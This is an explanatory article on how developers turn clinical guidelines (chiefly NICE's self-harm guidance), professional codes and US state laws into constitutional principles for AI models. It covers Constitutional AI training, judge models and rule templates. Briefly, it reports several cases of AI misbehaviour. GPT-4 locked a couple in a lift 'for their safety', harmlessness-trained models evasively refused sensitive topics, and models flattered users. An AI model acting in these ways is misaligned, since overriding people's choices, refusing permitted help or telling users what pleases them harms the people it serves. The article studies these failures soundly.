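# Turning clinical and professional guidelines into principles for AI models

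## What are a model constitution and a professional guideline?

A model constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train or instruct a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations for care that a committee writes after reviewing the evidence. Some developers and researchers now rewrite these guidelines, and the ethical codes of professions such as medicine, psychology and law, as principles for models. Most of the published work so far is about mental health.

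Suppose a person writes to a chatbot late at night that they have hurt themselves, that they are ashamed of it, and that they don't want yet another phone number. A clinician in England seeing the same person could consult *Self-harm* (2022), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the country's health and social care. The guideline recommends that a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment as soon as possible, in a private area where nobody can overhear. It advises against using risk scales, or sorting people into low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or decide who gets treatment. It separately advises people outside health care, such as teachers and prison staff, to treat the person with respect and compassion, deal with any immediate injury, call emergency services if necessary, seek advice from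 a health professional, and make sure the person knows where to find support.

NICE wrote this guidance for people, so someone at the chatbot company has to write an instruction for the model. "If a user mentions self-harm, give a crisis number" is short and easy to test, but it leaves out caring for the injury and showing compassion. "Respond as a caring professional would" leaves the model to fill in what a caring professional does. "Rate the user's risk as low, medium or high and offer help accordingly" is very close to what NICE advises against, though it sounds the most clinical of the three.

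### Three routes from text to behaviour

The company can give the model its chosen sentence in three ways. The quickest is a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before every conversation. This adds the principles to the model's input without changing the model itself, and the developer can reword them in a minute. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can happen when a model has only the text to work from. GPT-4 was given Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm, and was asked to play the controller of a lift during a deadly epidemic. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 concluded that it should lock them in the lift for their own safety. It released them only after being told in a later prompt that some time had passed. One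 dialogue is little evidence of how often this happens, but GPT-4 had the full text of the laws, and the problem came from how it interpreted "harm".

Training is the slower method. Developers use the principles to help produce or rank the examples the model learns from, so that the behaviour persists when the principles are no longer in the input. Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses its 2026 constitution at several stages of training, partly by having Claude write example conversations and rank answers using the constitution.

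The remaining route turns the text into a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria for grading an answer, and uses the grade as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the sort of answer that scores well. Scoring is straightforward in arithmetic, where a program can check the result. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric use, rubrics extend the method to tasks with no checkable answer. Replying to a distressed person is such a task. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tried rubric-based training in medicine and science. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and marked each as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Smaller models then trained on the resulting scores. Because rubrics from human experts were scarce, the language model worked from a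 reference answer to each question, so professional knowledge entered the rubrics only indirectly.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the training procedure that gave the field its vocabulary. Anthropic has changed its methods a good deal since, but the 2022 version is still the easiest one to use to see how a written sentence shapes a model's behaviour. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

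1. The model answers. In the wifi case it obliges, and names an app (an invented one) for the purpose.
2. The researchers append a critique request, which they draw at random from a set of 16 principles. This one asks for ways in which the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model's critique is that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
3. A matching revision request follows, and the model rewrites its answer, now advising against the hack. Critique and revision repeat until each prompt has four revisions, with a fresh random principle each time.
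4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the revised answers, which means that they continue its training on those examples. They mix in ordinary helpful answers to preserve its usefulness. The critiques drop out at this point.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each prompt. A judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares answers, receives the conversation, both answers and one principle from another set of 16. It assigns a probability to each option, and the training label for A is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). A label of 0.8 therefore records a fairly confident preference for A.
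6. A preference model learns from these labels to give any answer a single score. Its training data also include 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then moves the fine-tuned model towards answers with high scores.

Crowdworkers who compared the finished models in conversation judged this one less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, and Bai and colleagues found it "virtually never evasive". The comparison slightly favored this model because the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer an engaged answer to an evasive one when both were harmless. The researchers say this probably lowered the score of the older model trained to be both helpful and harmless.

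### Where the wording enters

He and colleagues point out that the text of a principle affects two of these steps, the critique and the preference judgment. In both, the model is given only the principle and not the discussion that led to it, whereas a court interpreting an unclear statute can look up how the legislators debated it.

A small fault in the wording of one principle can affect thousands of labels. With 16 principles drawn at random across 182,831 comparisons, each principle applied to about 11,400 labels, and in the earlier stage each applied to some 45,700 revisions. Suppose one of the 16 called for the answer showing "the most concern", and the judge model mistook gushing reassurance for concern in a third of the comparisons that used it. That would produce about 3,800 wrong labels, all wrong in the same direction. Random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but the preference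 model can learn a consistent bias. Bai and colleagues found that mixing 16 principles gave more robust scores than using one throughout, and the mixture would dilute the effect of a single badly worded principle. But their principles overlapped heavily, whereas a constitution with only one principle about self-harm would have no other principle on that subject to offset a fault in it.

Anthropic had probably met this problem before, when people rather than a model judged the answers. In earlier work, it asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless of two answers, and the model trained on their choices often refused to discuss sensitive subjects. Bai and colleagues think this probably happened because evasive answers such as "I can't answer that" are harmless, so the labels favoured them, but they did not test this explanation. Models trained for too long with Constitutional AI instead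 attached phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage over-reactive answers seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading the answers.

The labels also depend on which model does the judging. He et al. took 56 principles from Claude's earlier constitution, reworded them as requirements, and asked five judge models whether answers in real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85 per cent. This measure counts even one dissenter among the five judges as disagreement, and ruling on compliance is a different task from picking the better of two answers. Even so, a developer who swaps one judge model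 for another may get noticeably different labels from the same principles.

Only one of the 2022 principles came close to clinical practice. It asked for the kind of answer that a "thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist" would give. But friends and therapists often respond differently. A friend will usually reassure, while a therapist may withhold reassurance because it would feed the person's avoidance, or may gently question a distorted belief. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) uses these examples to argue that present constitutions are too general to produce clinically appropriate behaviour reliably. It calls for a clinical constitution written with the professions and with people who have lived experience. The paper presents an argument and does not report a trial. It also concedes that even an ideal constitution would reach the model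 only through a chain of judge and reward models, each of which would represent the written values imperfectly.

The 2022 procedure picks principles at random, without checking whether they apply to the conversation, so it could have picked the principle about misogyny for the wifi question. Broad principles still work under random selection, since almost any answer can be more or less polite. But a clinical recommendation holds only for certain people in certain circumstances, so a principle based on it has to state those limits unless the developer adds a step that selects principles by subject.

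### What a guideline contains

A recommendation in a clinical guideline usually identifies a population, a condition under which the advice applies, and an action. It also has a strength, meaning how firmly the committee advises the action. Three recommendations from NICE's self-harm guideline come apart like this:

| Population | Condition | Action | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who self-harm | None beyond the self-harm | A structured psychological intervention based on cognitive behavioural therapy, typically 4 to 10 sessions | "Offer" |
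| Children and young people | Significant difficulty in regulating emotion, and frequent self-harm | Dialectical behaviour therapy adapted for adolescents | "Consider" |
| Everyone who has self-harmed | None | Risk tools and scales to predict suicide or further self-harm | "Do not use" |

The strength of a recommendation is the easiest part to overlook, because a single verb can express it. GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence and recommendations, shows strength with a label or symbol. NICE decided against labels and shows it through wording. *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, a chapter of NICE's manual for its committees, explains the scale. A committee writes "offer" when it believes that the vast majority of practitioners and patients would choose the intervention, given the evidence. It writes "consider" when benefits and harms are more closely balanced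 and some people would decline. It uses "must" for legal duties, or when ignoring the advice would have serious consequences. NICE's advice on safety plans, the written plans that help a person through a crisis, begins with "consider". A developer who turns that into "always create a safety plan" has made the recommendation stronger than NICE intended.

The strength of a recommendation is also distinct from the quality of the evidence, which NICE assesses in separate review documents, often in tables that follow GRADE. For example, a committee may recommend firmly against a treatment merely because nobody has shown that it works. In a short web page on making decisions with its guidelines, NICE gives a simpler explanation, saying that it uses "offer" where there is clear and strong evidence of benefit and "consider" where the benefit is less certain. A developer who relied on that explanation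 alone would read every "consider" as a statement about the evidence, when it may reflect a real difference in what patients want.

Finally, the rationale explains why the committee made its recommendations. According to NICE's *Rationale and impact*, the committee's recommendations on consent drew on interviews and similar research, in which relatives wanted more involvement and people who had self-harmed felt that sharing information without their consent was a breach of trust. For those on safeguarding, it relied on its members' knowledge of current best practice and existing guidance. Both sets look equally official in the list of recommendations, and readers can learn how their basis differs only from the rationale. A developer looking for short sentences is more likely to skip the rationale than any other part of the guideline.

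### Codes and protocols

A professional code is a profession's statement of its members' ethical duties. The American Medical Association and the American Psychological Association each have one. Codes set out values that apply in every encounter, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and keeping proper boundaries, and leave the choice of treatment to other documents. Williams and colleagues observe that in clinical practice, a code is combined with long training, which teaches practitioners to apply it, and supervision by a colleague who watches for lapses and drift. A developer who copies the code into a constitution has to provide the training and supervision in some other way.

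A crisis protocol is narrower than a code or a guideline because it specifies what staff do in a particular emergency. *Self Harm and Suicidal Behaviour*, a local procedure for people who work with children in Kent and Medway in south-east England, comes close to one. Under it, any practitioner who learns that a child has self-harmed, or is contemplating self-harm or suicide, should talk with the child without delay and take any appropriate immediate safety action. This instruction is already nearly in the form of a rule for a model because it has a clear trigger and a clear action. The procedure is itself derived from other guidance. It was amended in May 2026 to follow changes in guidance from NICE and NHS England, so a developer who borrows from it is relying on someone else's interpretation of that guidance.

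### Why developers turn to guidelines, and whom guidelines were for

Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc manner for research purposes". Professional guidelines come from a more careful process. NICE publishes its recommendations with the reasons and evidence reviews behind them, and *Our principles* ties the credibility of its guidance to a process that is "transparent and contestable". NICE also updates its guidance. Its self-harm guideline replaced two older ones, from 2004 and 2011, and NICE last reviewed it in August 2024. Researchers have published criticism of the evidence review behind that guideline's advice against risk tools. Williams and colleagues see written values for models as open to challenge in the same way, since a clinician, a regulator or a user from another culture can object only to values that somebody has stated.

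The intended readers also differ. NICE expects professionals to take the guideline fully into account alongside the person's needs and preferences, but says that applying the recommendations is not mandatory and does not override their responsibility to decide what suits the person. NICE can leave that decision to them because most have training and many have a supervisor. They can examine the patient, ask a colleague, and come back the next morning. Even the advice for teachers and prison staff is written for someone who is physically present. NICE asks them to establish as soon as possible how severe the injury is and how distressed the person seems, whereas a chatbot in a text conversation has only what the person chooses to type.

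## Which documents can supply principles, and do a professional's duties apply to a machine?

A developer writing principles for how a model should respond to the person who has hurt themselves can draw on at least five kinds of document, each with a gap in a different part of the conversation.

| Source | What a developer can take from it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical practice guideline, such as NICE's on self-harm | Actions for a stated group of people, with a strength and a rationale | Conduct outside that condition, and anything about software |
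| Professional code, such as those of the AMA, the APA and the American Bar Association | Duties that hold in every encounter, such as honesty and confidentiality | What to do about a particular illness or legal problem |
| Governance guidance, such as the World Health Organization's on AI for health | Aims for companies and governments, such as accountability | Almost any sentence that would settle how to answer a message |
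| Crisis protocol, such as the one from Kent and Medway | A trigger and an immediate action | Everything before and after the emergency |
| Review of AI risks | Harms that older documents had no reason to mention, such as dependence on a chatbot | What a good answer would look like instead |

The APA divides its code into general principles, which psychologists should aspire to, and standards, which it enforces. A developer could turn the general principles into broad aims and look for fixed rules among the standards. The AMA publishes nine short principles and a much longer set of opinions that apply them. The nine principles would fit easily into a system prompt, but most of the practical detail is in the opinions. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, often with changes, so a principle copied from the model text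 may not match the rule where the user lives.

Governance guidance is harder to use in a conversation. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance has six principles, including protecting autonomy and ensuring transparency, and is written for governments, companies and health services. A company can act on "ensure transparency" by publishing how it tested a product, but the principle gives a model very little help in replying to a frightened user.

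Committees that wrote clinical guidelines with weekly appointments in mind had no reason to address someone who can ask for reassurance forty times in a night. Reviews of AI risks fill this gap. Williams and colleagues warn that over weeks of use, a chatbot may weaken a person's sense of agency, displace their relationships or amplify a distorted belief, even though no single reply looks dangerous. They point to SIM-VAIL, a framework for detecting exchanges in which seemingly supportive answers accumulate and help sustain the user's problem.

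### The case for a clinical constitution

Williams and colleagues want a document that combines these materials. They argue that in present constitutions, the working definition of helpfulness, which rewards answers the user likes, takes priority over general values. As evidence, they cite studies showing that models still flatter and agree with users even though developers have committed to preventing it.

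Someone with health anxiety might ask for the third time whether a headache could be a tumour. A principle that calls for honesty and care permits a third reassurance, because it would be true and kind. A therapist might withhold it, because each reassurance brings brief relief and teaches the person to keep asking. To get that behaviour from a model, a developer would have to write a principle about repeated requests for reassurance. The paper proposes three priorities that could lead to such principles: long-term wellbeing over immediate reassurance, autonomy over dependency, and honest engagement over "collusive validation", which means agreeing with a person in a way that keeps the problem going.

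According to the paper, the professions have already codified these priorities, for which it cites the APA's code and the ethical framework of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy. But for its two most specific examples, withholding reassurance that reinforces avoidance and gently challenging a distorted belief, it cites a manual of cognitive therapy for depression. This suggests that the codes may not be specific enough, and that a clinical constitution would also need treatment manuals. But a manual belongs to one school of therapy. A cognitive therapist might test the belief "everyone at work despises me" against the evidence, while a person-centred counsellor might focus on the feeling and let the client lead.

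This is presumably why Williams and colleagues ask for a constitution that allows "a defensible range of therapeutic stances" and suits the cultures of the people using it, while holding all answers to a minimum standard. They do not explain how a model should choose between stances in a given conversation. This matters in training because a judge model that compares a cognitive answer with a person-centred one has to pick one. If the constitution gives no basis for choosing, the judge model's own biases will decide the training label.

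The constitution is only one of three levels in their scheme, which copies the code, training and supervision of human practitioners:

1. Value specification states the values explicitly, in the constitution.
2. Training embeds the values in the model. It would use clinically informed data and rewards that give credit for useful friction as well as helpfulness.
3. Oversight would follow users' conversations across sessions, provide a route for escalating concerns and record harmful events. Problems found here would send the developer back to revise the values or the training.

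A developer would establish what the paper calls alignment plausibility by showing that all three levels point towards safe and beneficial results. Williams and colleagues want regulators to ask developers for this, much as they ask manufacturers to explain the biological pathway by which a medical product works. They illustrate the idea with a fictional product, TheraGPT, and acknowledge that the science for checking such claims is still immature.

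### The lawyers' objection

Williams and colleagues assume that a practitioner's commitments make sense for a model. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had small groups of mental health and legal experts draft rules for a model, and some of the lawyers disagreed with that assumption. The starting materials included a request that the rules draw on real professional practice. One lawyer suggested removing the request because rules of professional responsibility "don't apply to non-lawyers". A participant in another group made the same point, and a colleague added that if lawyers' ethical rules did apply, the model could not even begin to suggest answers.

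These remarks come from three people in 90-minute sessions. Nine of the twelve legal participants were still studying for a law degree, although all had at least two years of work with clients. Their point about authority is plainly right, since a disciplinary body can strike off a lawyer but not a model. A developer can still use a sentence from a code without being subject to the code. The same two groups did something similar, keeping much of the code's content while rejecting it as an authority. Both told the model to disclose early on that the conversation lacked the confidentiality a client would expect. One also wanted it to ask for the user's jurisdiction before giving full answers, and to hand over to a lawyer once privileged information came up (information that the law protects because a client shared it with a lawyer).

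Whether a duty survives the move to a machine depends on what it presupposes. Four duties show how much this varies.

**Confidentiality** assumes a practitioner who can keep a secret and a law that supports them in doing so. The Illinois General Assembly's 2025 *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* protects the records of licensed professionals and what people seeking therapy tell them. When someone talks only to a chatbot, no such professional is involved, and the model doesn't control the company's logs, who reads them, or whether a court orders their release. A model trained to "keep what the client tells you confidential" would probably tell users their conversation is private.

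One group of mental health experts in the PolicyPad sessions came close to this mistake. They wanted the model to explain early on, as therapists do, when it would break confidentiality, and to remind the user when one of those conditions arose that the setting was not confidential. When a therapist lists the exceptions, the client can conclude that everything else is protected. A user who hears the same list from a chatbot may wrongly conclude the same. To be accurate, the chatbot would say plainly, before the user shares anything sensitive, that the conversation does not have the protection of therapy.

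**The duty to protect a third party** comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him briefly and let him go, nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient seriously endangers another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. States have since written their own versions. Tennessee's requires a qualified mental health professional or behaviour analyst to warn or protect an identified victim, according to the State of Tennessee's *2024 legislative summary* (2024).

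The therapist in *Tarasoff* had met the patient, knew who he was, and could call the police. A chatbot may have only a username, and may be unable to distinguish a threat from a short story or an angry exaggeration. Whether it can contact anyone depends on the tools the developer has given it. Automatic reporting is also risky at scale. Suppose ten of a million users pose a real danger, and a detector catches nine of them while wrongly flagging one in every thousand of the rest. The company would send the police about a thousand false reports along with nine true ones. A principle can therefore cover only part of the duty. The model should refuse to help with the plan, take the threat seriously, urge the person to get help, and pass the conversation to human reviewers if the company employs them, but the company must make any decision to warn a victim or call the police.

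**Informed consent** presupposes a treatment that someone can describe beforehand and a practitioner who checks that the person understands it. Many chatbot users accepted the terms of use months earlier, perhaps for an unrelated task, and a conversation can drift into something like therapy without the user ever agreeing to it. Illinois does not count acceptance of general terms of use as consent when licensed professionals use AI on recordings or transcripts of sessions. That definition does not cover these chatbot users, but the same reasoning applies. A restated principle could tell the model to describe any structured exercise before starting it, ask whether the person wants to try it, and stop when they want to stop. The model would still have no reliable way to check the person's age or capacity to decide.

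**A licence to practise** can only be held by a person who has passed examinations and can lose the right to work. A constitution cannot put a model in that position, so the model's only remaining duty here is to be honest that it has no licence.

### Which duties transfer

Duties that concern the other person's needs apply to a machine with little change. They include telling the truth, treating people without discrimination, recognising the limits of one's competence and not exploiting someone's distress. Tone still varies by profession. In the PolicyPad sessions, the mental health experts considered empathy essential, while the legal experts thought it undesirable.

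Confidentiality, consent, the protection of others and professional boundaries all need restating for a chatbot. The ban on friendships and sexual relationships with clients was written for therapists, who have private lives outside work. A chatbot has no private life, but a company can design it to encourage attachment. The chatbot's duty might therefore be to avoid presenting itself as a replacement for other people and to keep romantic role-play out of conversations about mental health.

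Some professional duties do not apply to a model, such as holding a licence, reporting an impaired colleague and arranging for patients' records on retirement. Someone may still have to do the equivalent work. For instance, if a new version of a model starts to give worse advice, only the company can notice the problem and withdraw that version.

People who want professional standards applied in full can accept the lawyer's remark and conclude instead that if a lawyer's duties would prevent a model from suggesting answers, the model should not suggest them. The professions created these duties because clients are vulnerable, and clients are no less vulnerable when they talk to software. Exempting models would also let a company offer much the same service as a practitioner while having fewer obligations. Gretchen Rydin, a sponsor of Colorado's 2026 law on AI in psychotherapy, told Digital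 Health Insights (2026) that the law requires a licensed human to provide all clinical treatment and psychotherapy. In an earlier study that Feng and colleagues cite, legal experts unanimously agreed that AI should not recommend actions, but participants in Feng and colleagues' own study were divided.

This argument is convincing for products sold as therapy or legal advice, but less so for a general chatbot that receives a message about self-harm at night, because refusing to engage also has consequences for the person. Some of the mental health experts concluded that a model acting like a therapist might be acceptable as a temporary measure for people facing long waits for care. One legal group proposed a compromise in which the model answers "what can I do" questions and refers "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. That would suit a tenant in a dispute with a landlord, but a person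 who asks what they should do about a bleeding wound needs an answer straight away.

### What the statutes require and forbid

Several US states have begun to settle parts of this question by law. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health, and exempts peer support, religious counselling and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Licensed professionals may not let an AI system detect clients' emotions or engage in therapeutic communication with them. Therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy in response to distress.

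Vermont followed in June 2026 with *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026), which allows a company to offer mental health services only through a mental health professional or as part of an approved research study. Its definition also includes reassurance and empathy, but as forms of clinical support within communication intended to diagnose, treat or support recovery.

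Under these definitions, the more faithfully a constitution follows a clinical guideline, the closer the product comes to what the law reserves for professionals. NICE's recommendation of 4 to 10 sessions of structured psychological intervention clearly describes therapy. Its advice to teachers and prison staff, to show compassion and make sure the person knows where to find support, looks much safer as a source. The Illinois wording does not make clear whether a general assistant that comforts a distressed user is providing a service to "improve" their mental health.

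The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026) restricts what licensed practitioners do with AI and what anyone claims about it. This is narrower than the prohibition on AI therapy chatbots described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). A practitioner may let an AI system communicate therapeutically with a client only while the practitioner takes part in real time. For everyone else, the law forbids wording that presents the system as providing psychotherapy or as equivalent to a licensed therapist, or that promises confidentiality comparable to a therapist's. It covers a system's outputs as well as its advertising, so a sentence the model generates could break the law. Tools for journaling, breathing exercises, safety planning and crisis directories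 are exempt if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care.

Becker's attributes the bans largely to the states' power to license mental health professionals. It also lists 2026 laws in Maine, Rhode Island and Tennessee. Four more states appear in law firm summaries: Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) and a note by Hooper Lundy.

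| State | In force from | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 1 July 2026 | Developers may not present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | 29 July 2026 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy |
| Rhode Island | 1 January 2027 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not leave treatment decisions to AI |
| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Companion chatbots must detect suicidal ideation and refer users to crisis services |
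| Washington | 1 January 2027 | New rules for companion chatbots, following California's lead |
| Nebraska | 1 July 2027 | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not claim to provide professional mental health care |
| Idaho | 1 July 2027 | Rules close to Nebraska's |

Other states require disclosures instead of banning mental health chatbots. Utah allows chatbots that make the proper disclosures, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*, which also reports that lawmakers are considering licensing rules for AI in nursing and legal services.

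The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually known as SB 243, regulates chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Their operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the operator must show a notification referring them to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many of these notifications they issued. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that a separate California law, AB 489, forbids developers from implying that an AI system's output comes from a licensed health professional.

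The person who did not want another phone number would therefore still get one from a companion chatbot in California, whatever its constitution advised. Because the law requires a notification, the app could probably display the number itself, leaving the model free to ask about the injury and respond to the shame. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which is harder to reconcile with clinical guidance. NICE objects to using scales to predict whether someone will act on suicidal thoughts, which is different from measuring whether they have them. But a developer who met the requirement with a questionnaire, and then used the score to decide how much help each user received, would be doing what NICE advises against.

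## How is a guideline turned into principles, step by step?

Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) give the best-known published account of the procedure, in one sentence of *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*. They identified the main themes in their sources, translated them into "explicit, actionable rules", and refined the rules through repeated review. The themes included crisis protocols, adherence to therapeutic guidelines, bias in emotional conversations and the handling of vulnerable users. They produced four principles and paired each with a vague version for comparison.

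| Specific principle | Vague counterpart |
|---|---|
| Use professional help for serious mental health concerns | Prioritize safety and avoiding harm |
| Provide evidence-based self-care suggestions | Promoting user well-being |
| Use empathetic, non-judgmental language | Convey understanding |
| Include relevant crisis resources (988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline) | Ensure access to critical resources |

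The paper calls its sources guidelines, but the three works it cites are reviews of language models in mental health. It does not connect any principle to a passage in them, and no principle is obviously derived from the theme of bias. The principle about crisis resources does not specify when to offer them, so read literally it applies to someone who can't sleep before an exam. It also names an American service, which would not help the person in England who has hurt themselves.

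A developer following the same three steps therefore has to fill in many details. Some can come from medical informatics, the field that puts clinical knowledge into computer systems, and some from newer research on constitutions.

### Extracting the themes

The first step is to split the guideline into single recommendations. The first 12 of the 15 sections in NICE's self-harm guideline contain 102 numbered recommendations, and many combine several actions. The one for teachers and prison staff has six bullet points, ranging from showing respect to making a safeguarding referral. Each action needs its own entry that states who it applies to and under what condition.

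Those conditions are often in a separate sentence from the advice. NICE recommends that mental health professionals discuss ways of reducing harm, such as distraction techniques and wound hygiene. The recommendation just before it limits this approach to people in ongoing care who cannot yet resist the urge to self-harm, and only after a discussion with the wider team. If a developer copied only the list of techniques, the model would offer them to anyone.

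Next, the developer codes the entries by giving each a short label for its subject, such as "injury", "tone", "referral" or "how services are organised". Two people should label the same sample separately, because their disagreements often reveal entries with more than one meaning. The developer then groups related labels into themes and merges duplicates. NICE gives health professionals, emergency departments and non-health professionals nearly the same list of things to establish as soon as possible. But the emergency department's list also covers the person's willingness to accept treatment and the level of nursing observation, so the developer has to compare the lists before merging them.

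Finally, the developer decides what to do with each entry and records the reason. The company can still act on some recommendations that make no sense for a model.

| NICE's recommendation | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the person with respect, dignity and compassion | Principle | It applies in any conversation |
| Do not offer drug treatment specifically to reduce self-harm | Principle, reworded | A model cannot prescribe, but users may ask it whether a drug would help |
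| Schools should have a designated lead for self-harm policy | Task for the company | A model cannot appoint anyone |
| Minimise the number of different staff the person sees | Task for the company | It depends on whether the product remembers earlier conversations |
| Offer a structured psychological intervention | Dropped | It needs trained and supervised staff, and may count as therapy under state law |
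| Keep the emergency department's waiting area close to staff | Dropped | A chatbot has no waiting area |

This record lets a clinician who reviews the constitution object to what the developer left out as well as to what it contains.

### Writing each rule

A template makes it harder to leave out part of a recommendation. The one below has six fields, filled in with NICE's advice to non-health professionals about physical injuries.

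| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The user says they have injured themselves and has not said that the injury is treated |
| Action | Ask how serious the injury is, give basic first aid advice, and tell them to call emergency services if necessary |
| Exceptions | After an overdose or poisoning, direct them to urgent medical advice at once |
| Strength | "Should" |
| Reason | To prevent further harm. NICE found no research evidence and relied on its committee's knowledge |
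| Source | NICE guideline NG225, September 2022, recommendation 1.8.1 |

The text given to the model includes the trigger, action and exceptions. It can also include a short reason, which may help the model in situations the writer did not foresee. The other fields are mainly for the people who maintain the constitution.

The template is in effect a short version of the Guideline Elements Model (GEM), which Richard Shiffman and colleagues published in 2000. GEM is a set of tags for marking up a guideline's text. It separates conditional recommendations, which apply only in stated circumstances, from imperative ones, which apply to everyone the guideline covers. Within a conditional recommendation, separate tags mark what the clinician has to check, the action, the reason, the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. The tags surround the original wording, so a reader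 can compare each tag with the words it marks.

Boxwala and colleagues (2011) describe four levels between a published guideline and working software. Applied to the same advice about injuries, they look like this:

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | Published prose | NICE's recommendation for teachers and prison staff |
| Semi-structured | Prose organised into separate parts | The completed template |
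| Structured | Defined terms and explicit logic | If the user reports an injury from the past 24 hours and no treatment, ask about bleeding |
| Executable | Code in a particular product | A program that detects such a report and displays an emergency number |

Ordinary hospital software works only at the executable level, so programmers have to define every vague term, for instance by replacing "high blood pressure" with a number. A language model can act on semi-structured prose directly. This saves a great deal of work, but it also lets people leave a term like "immediate concern" about someone's safety undefined, and the model may interpret it differently from one conversation to the next.

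Another tool from medical informatics, the GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA), helps to find such terms. Shiffman and colleagues (2005) developed its 31 questions to find obstacles in a guideline before anyone tries to apply it. They considered two of the ten groups of questions critical. Decidability is whether readers would consistently agree that the condition holds, and executability is whether the action is clear enough to carry out. The first principle in Lyu and colleagues' table has problems with both. Clinicians could disagree about whether grief or a single panic attack is a "serious mental health concern", and a model cannot "use professional help", though presumably it was meant to recommend it. A developer could check decidability by giving several clinicians and the judge model the same 20 conversations and asking each whether the condition holds.

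Rules can also conflict. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in OpenAI's published specification for its models by tagging each rule with whether it encourages or forbids something, which stage of the interaction it governs, its subject, and which other rules have a similar intent. It then settles conflicts in a fixed order. Rules for earlier stages take priority, then prohibitions over encouragements, rules with exceptions over those without, and more detailed rules over less detailed ones.

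The tags would be useful for a clinical constitution, but the order could be dangerous. If two rules governed the same stage, a ban on medical advice would outrank an instruction to help someone stop a wound from bleeding, just because the ban is a prohibition. It would be safer to rank clinical rules by how much harm breaking them would cause.

### Wording and selecting the principles

In constitutional AI, the judge model must be able to use a principle to choose between two answers. To produce such principles, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, rewrite each source item twice. For example, "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data" first becomes a statement about what the assistant should not disclose, and then an instruction to choose the response that does not disclose it. They had a language model rewrite 185 items, checked the results by hand, and found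 that about 88 per cent needed no correction. One rewrite that needed correction was "Choose the response that seems like a friend", which describes the response, rather than the assistant, as a friend. The items were mostly short and general, so clinical recommendations with several conditions would probably need more correction.

The study also tested whether wording matters. It used 1,800 conversations, each with two possible answers and a record of which one people preferred. A small judge model, Llama-3-8B, chose between each pair of answers once for each of the 185 principles. Its choices matched the human ones 57.8 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Positively worded principles, such as one asking for the most helpful response, had 27 per cent higher odds of a match than negatively worded ones. The difference is smaller in percentage points, since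 if a negatively worded principle matched 55 per cent of the time, a positively worded one would match about 61 per cent of the time.

After training, the pattern seemed to reverse. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on principles drawn from a set of 58 that Anthropic had published, then had a judge compare its answers with the original model's, one principle at a time. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negative, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were positive. They suggest that specific prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract aims.

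That explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of wording from that of subject. The negative principles near the top were largely about subjects like cultural sensitivity and caution with medical advice, while many positive ones near the bottom were about benefiting humanity or respecting rights. The lowest score went to a negative principle about ethical sensitivity. A fair test would be to train models on the same principle worded positively and negatively. Across all 58 principles, the judge preferred the trained model's answers only 45.5 per cent of the time, so on this measure training on the constitution made the model slightly worse at following the constitution overall.

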